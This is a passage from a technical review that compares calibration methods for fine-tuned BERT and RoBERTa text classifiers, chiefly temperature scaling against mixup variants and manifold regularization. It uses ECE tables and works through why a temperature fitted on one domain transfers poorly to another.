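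The manifold method's ECE is on average 1.5 points lower than temperature scaling's. In the setting with all 20 newsgroups, the ECE is 4.4% for the manifold method and 8.2% for temperature scaling, while the gap in the other five settings averages 1.1 points. Temperature scaling usually achieves an ECE below 8.2% on data similar to the training data. The paper's set sizes match the newsgroup collection's standard split, in which the test posts are newer than the training posts. A temperature fitted on held-out training posts may therefore have been slightly wrong for the test posts.

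Kong and colleagues didn't fit a temperature to the manifold model. If that model is still overconfident, or still underconfident, on most texts, a temperature would reduce the error further, so their results may understate what manifold regularization and temperature scaling can achieve together. We also can't tell from them whether the manifold model would still outperform other training methods if all of them were given a temperature.

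Park and Caragea applied temperature scaling to all their models. For BERT on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, temperature scaling alone gives ECEs of 1.14%, 0.97% and 0.85%. Guided mixup without it gives higher ECEs of 1.29%, 2.05% and 2.01%. The same is true of RoBERTa, with ECEs of 0.84%, 0.88% and 0.76% for temperature scaling and 1.34%, 2.47% and 1.24% for guided mixup.

When both models are temperature-scaled, guided mixup has the lower ECE in three of the six comparisons and plain training in the other three. None of these differences is more than twice its standard error. Both methods already have ECEs of about 1%, which leaves little room for improvement.

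Even after temperature scaling, ordinary mixup is less well calibrated here than plain training, with average ECEs of 2.4% to 3.5% against about 1%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image experiments, where mixup often made networks harder to calibrate after training.

### Other domains

The next table gives ECE in percent on the three other domains. Each temperature comes from the training domain, which is SNLI for MNLI, QQP for TwitterPPDB and SWAG for HellaSWAG.

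| Model and method | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, temperature alone | 3.61 | 7.15 | 12.83 |
| BERT, guided mixup alone | 2.73 | 5.69 | 5.49 |
| BERT, input mixup and temperature | 3.56 | 5.03 | 4.24 |
| BERT, input mixup, label smoothing and temperature | 2.31 | 4.58 | 3.95 |
| BERT, guided mixup and temperature | 3.50 | 3.16 | 4.11 |
| BERT, guided mixup, label smoothing and temperature | 1.70 | 3.54 | 3.28 |
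| RoBERTa, temperature alone | 1.46 | 7.86 | 11.22 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup alone | 1.41 | 3.94 | 2.40 |
| RoBERTa, input mixup and temperature | 5.65 | 5.41 | 3.90 |
| RoBERTa, input mixup, label smoothing and temperature | 1.82 | 3.09 | 2.41 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup and temperature | 1.18 | 1.89 | 2.08 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup, label smoothing and temperature | 1.60 | 2.67 | 1.70 |

On MNLI, temperature scaling brings the plain models' calibration close to that of guided mixup. On TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG it barely helps them, and guided mixup is far better calibrated with or without it. When both the plain and guided mixup models are scaled, guided mixup's calibration error is 4 to 9 points lower on these two datasets, a difference of more than five times the standard error in each case. This is the best evidence that mixup can improve a language model's calibration in ways that a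 temperature fitted on the training domain can't.

But much of that benefit doesn't depend on choosing the partners. For BERT, ordinary input mixup with a temperature almost matches guided mixup with a temperature on MNLI and HellaSWAG, though its ECE is 1.9 points higher on TwitterPPDB. The guidance matters more for RoBERTa, where it lowers ECE by 1.8 to 4.5 points. When both kinds of mixup also use label smoothing, however, guided mixup's ECE is only 0.2 to 1.0 points lower across all datasets and both models.

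Guided mixup also preserves accuracy better than input mixup does, but this may be due to its heavy weighting of real texts rather than its choice of partners.

Temperature scaling also changes the ablation results. Replacing the AUM split with a random one raises ECE in other domains by an average of 6.8 points before scaling but only 0.8 points after it, and for BERT the random split is then slightly better. Removing any one of the other components still raises ECE by a little over 2 points after scaling, compared with 4 to 6 points before. Temperature scaling can therefore replace most of what the AUM split contributes, without the preliminary training run that the split requires.

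### Why a temperature fails to transfer

Desai and Durrett report the best temperature for each dataset, so readers can see how far the fitted temperature was from the best one for the new domain.

| Model and domains | Temperature for the training domain | Temperature for the new domain | ECE in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI to MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.0 → 3.6 |
| BERT, QQP to TwitterPPDB | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.5 → 7.2 |
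| BERT, SWAG to HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.6 → 12.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI to MNLI | 1.16 | 1.25 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| RoBERTa, QQP to TwitterPPDB | 1.39 | 2.79 | 9.6 → 7.9 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG to HellaSWAG | 1.10 | 2.77 | 11.9 → 11.2 |

Scaling halves the error, or better, when the two temperatures are close, and does little when they are far apart.

The right temperature depends on how often the model is right at a given size of logit. In a two-class task, suppose the predicted class leads by a logit margin $m$ and such predictions are right with frequency $a$. The temperature that makes confidence equal accuracy is

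$$T = \frac{m}{\log\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

If BERT has a margin of 4 on some pairs of Quora questions and is right about 95% of them, its unscaled confidence is 98% and the right temperature is 4/2.94 = 1.36. If it has the same margin on some pairs of tweets but is right about only 80% of them, the right temperature is 4/1.39 = 2.9. These figures are invented, but the temperatures are close to the ones Desai and Durrett found. With the Quora temperature, BERT would still be 95% confident about the tweets. The held-out Quora questions contain no information about BERT's accuracy on the tweets, so fitting the temperature more carefully or on more questions wouldn't help.

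Mixup doesn't use the tweets either, but it changes how the network computes its logits. If it shrinks the margins on unfamiliar texts, confidence can fall more on those texts than on familiar ones. Temperature scaling gives two texts with the same logits the same confidence, even if only one of them is unfamiliar.

Image experiments point to the same weakness. When Wen and colleagues combined their class-by-class version of mixup with temperature scaling, calibration improved on the ordinary test images but not on out-of-distribution ones. Chidambaram and Ge proved that a single temperature also isn't enough when classes overlap.

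### Why a temperature helps mixup models

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE of input mixup in all 12 of Park and Caragea's comparisons, usually by half or more. For BERT on MNLI, ECE falls from 19.5% to 3.6%. A single temperature can do this if the model is underconfident on both the training domain and the new one, or overconfident on both. When mixup makes a model underconfident on both, a temperature below 1 raises its confidence on both. For example, a three-class model with logits (2, 0, 0) has a confidence of 79%, and a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 90%.

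In these experiments, though, BERT with input mixup was probably overconfident. Its accuracy on HellaSWAG was 33.2% and its ECE was 10.9%. With four possible endings, confidence can't fall below 25%, so a model that was underconfident throughout could have an ECE of at most 8.2%. Scaling with the temperature from SWAG cut the ECE on HellaSWAG to 4.2%, which suggests that the model was overconfident on both datasets and that the temperature was above 1.

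This could explain why mixup followed by a temperature does so much better on HellaSWAG than a temperature alone. Plain BERT's confidence is about right on SWAG, so its fitted temperature is close to 1 and does little to reduce its overconfidence on HellaSWAG. If mixup makes BERT overconfident on SWAG too, the search finds a higher temperature, which also reduces overconfidence on HellaSWAG. Park and Caragea don't report the temperatures of their mixup models, which would show whether this happens. If it does, part of mixup's apparent advantage in other domains comes from a higher temperature, and raising the temperature of plain BERT might achieve something similar while worsening its calibration on SWAG.

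Chidambaram and Ge found the opposite on images, where temperature scaling hardly changed the ECE of mixup models. Their fitted temperatures seem to have been poor, so their result is weak evidence that text and images differ.

### Foreign inputs

In Kong and colleagues' results, temperature scaling raises plain BERT's out-of-distribution detection score, NBAUCC, in all six settings, which contradicts their claim that scaling can't improve calibration on out-of-distribution data. Scaling also beats input mixup in four of the six. When film reviews are the out-of-distribution inputs to the newsgroup classifier, scaling raises the score from 21.65% to 32.64%, and the manifold method reaches 63.92%.

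How far temperature scaling falls short of the manifold method depends on the type of out-of-distribution text. It achieves 40% to 56% of the manifold method's improvement over plain BERT on classes left out of training, but only 16% to 41% on texts from a different source, such as film reviews or news.

Part of the gain from temperature scaling arises because lowering confidence on all texts raises NBAUCC. But the manifold method gets its high scores with a lower ECE than temperature scaling, a combination that raising the temperature can't reproduce.

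With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change which texts get the lowest confidence. Suppose a foreign text has logits (3, 0, 0) and a familiar one has (2, 0, −10). At $T = 1$, the foreign text has the higher confidence, 91% against 88%. At $T = 2$, the familiar text does, 73% against 69%, because two other classes gain probability for the foreign text and only one gains much for the familiar text. Scaling can therefore improve or worsen the separation between foreign and familiar texts, but the detection scores don't show how much of either happened here.

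### Baselines, tuning and noise

These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Park and Caragea compare their own models with results copied from Desai and Durrett, but the two papers report different learning rates. Desai and Durrett list 0.00002 for BERT and 0.00001 for RoBERTa, while Park and Caragea list the reverse. One paper may contain a misprint, but if not, the plain and mixup models differ in learning rate as well as mixup.

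The results for label smoothing with temperature scaling look wrong. On familiar data, scaling raised the ECE of the smoothed models in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. The search covered temperatures from 0.01 to 5, including 1, which leaves a model unchanged, so choosing the temperature with the lowest calibration error on held-out data from the same source shouldn't make calibration consistently worse. The search may have compared the predictions with smoothed labels instead of the true ones. Label smoothing with a properly fitted temperature may therefore be a stronger competitor than either paper shows.

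Guided mixup has its largest lead on HellaSWAG, but the two halves of that dataset's development set give very different results. Plain BERT's ECE was 12.6% on the half used for testing and 2.2% on the other half, while RoBERTa's accuracy was 41.7% on the test half and 59.0% on the other. Random halves of about 5,000 questions each wouldn't differ that much, so either the split wasn't random or the two sets of figures come from different models. TwitterPPDB is better evidence for guided mixup because plain BERT is overconfident on both halves, with ECEs of 8.5% and 11.3%.

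Kong and colleagues tuned most of the competing methods for ECE, which favours those methods. Desai and Durrett also chose each temperature by its calibration error, so temperature scaling directly optimises the score used to judge it, at least on familiar data. Mixup and guided mixup train on cross-entropy, so they improve ECE only indirectly.

Kong and colleagues also don't report the spread between runs or the number of bins. Their lead over temperature scaling is 0.4 points on the 100 Web of Science fields and 0.7 points on the 15 newsgroups, which could easily be chance. Park and Caragea give standard deviations and use 10 bins, but about 90% of answers on SNLI and QQP are right, so most confidences probably fall in the top bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out.

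### Training time and held-out labels

Temperature scaling is by far the fastest method to add to a finished model. Desai and Durrett tried 500 temperatures for each model and dataset, and all of these searches together took less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. Ordinary hidden-state mixup also adds almost no training time. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, adding mixup and two changes to the loss lengthened one training run from 840.7 to 841.9 seconds.

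The two specialised methods require more computation. Manifold regularization takes about five times as many passes through BERT per update as plain training, and guided mixup needs a preliminary fine-tuning run and a similarity search. This is manageable for a BERT classifier, since Park and Caragea trained all their models on a single graphics card in under 24 hours. Five times the training computation would be a serious objection for a much larger model.

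Temperature scaling needs labelled texts that the model hasn't trained on. Kong and colleagues set aside a fifth of their labelled data, which is 1,753 posts in the smallest case. An accuracy of 87% measured on that many posts has a sampling error of 0.8 points, so a temperature fitted to them should get average confidence about right. With 500 posts, the error would be 1.5 points. The competing methods used the same held-out texts to choose their settings, so temperature scaling had no extra labels. Its need for held-out labels would be a disadvantage only if someone used mixup or manifold regularization with fixed settings and trained on every labelled text.

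A few hundred labels from the new domain would be more useful, because practitioners could use them to fit a new temperature. Desai and Durrett found the best temperatures for MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG but don't report the resulting ECE. Without those figures, we can't tell whether guided mixup beats a temperature fitted to the new domain.

### Tests by other researchers

*Bag of Tricks* independently tests hidden-state mixup, but it doesn't include temperature scaling or data from other domains. It compares calibration methods for BERT and RoBERTa on TREC questions in six classes, SST-2 film reviews and posts from all 20 newsgroups, using either the full training sets or 10% of them. The table gives the average ECE over the three datasets, in percent. The Brier loss replaces cross-entropy with the Brier score in training, and random word edits include synonym replacement, insertion,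 deletion and swapping.

| Training method | RoBERTa, full data | RoBERTa, 10% | BERT, full data | BERT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Label smoothing | 5.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Random word edits | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Hidden-state mixup | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Brier loss and entropy penalty | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Brier loss, entropy penalty, mixup and ensemble | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

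Mixup lowers ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons with plain training, but only by about one point on average. Random word edits, which don't change the labels, do about as well. Changing the loss lowers ECE more than either. The combination in the last row works best, but it requires training several models. One mixup result is doubtful because the paper prints identical figures for RoBERTa on 10% of TREC for mixup alone and for mixup combined with the Brier loss and the entropy penalty.

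The newsgroup results suggest that tuning accounts for part of mixup's success in Kong and colleagues' experiments. Both papers fine-tuned BERT on the same number of posts and tested it on the same number. Hidden-state mixup lowered ECE from 11.6% to 7.8% in Kong and colleagues' experiments, but only from 10.0% to 8.9% in *Bag of Tricks*. Kong and colleagues chose the mixing strength with the best ECE from values up to 4, while *Bag of Tricks* chose the one with the best accuracy from values up to 1. Most people tune classifiers for accuracy, so they should expect the smaller gain. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 8.2% in Kong and colleagues' experiments, without any tuning of the training.

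Another approach is to train a model on data about its own reliability. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared these learnable methods with fixed ones such as label smoothing, and report that the learnable methods greatly reduced confidence in wrong predictions. This is a more demanding goal than lowering ECE, because temperature scaling can correct average confidence while leaving many wrong predictions with high confidence.
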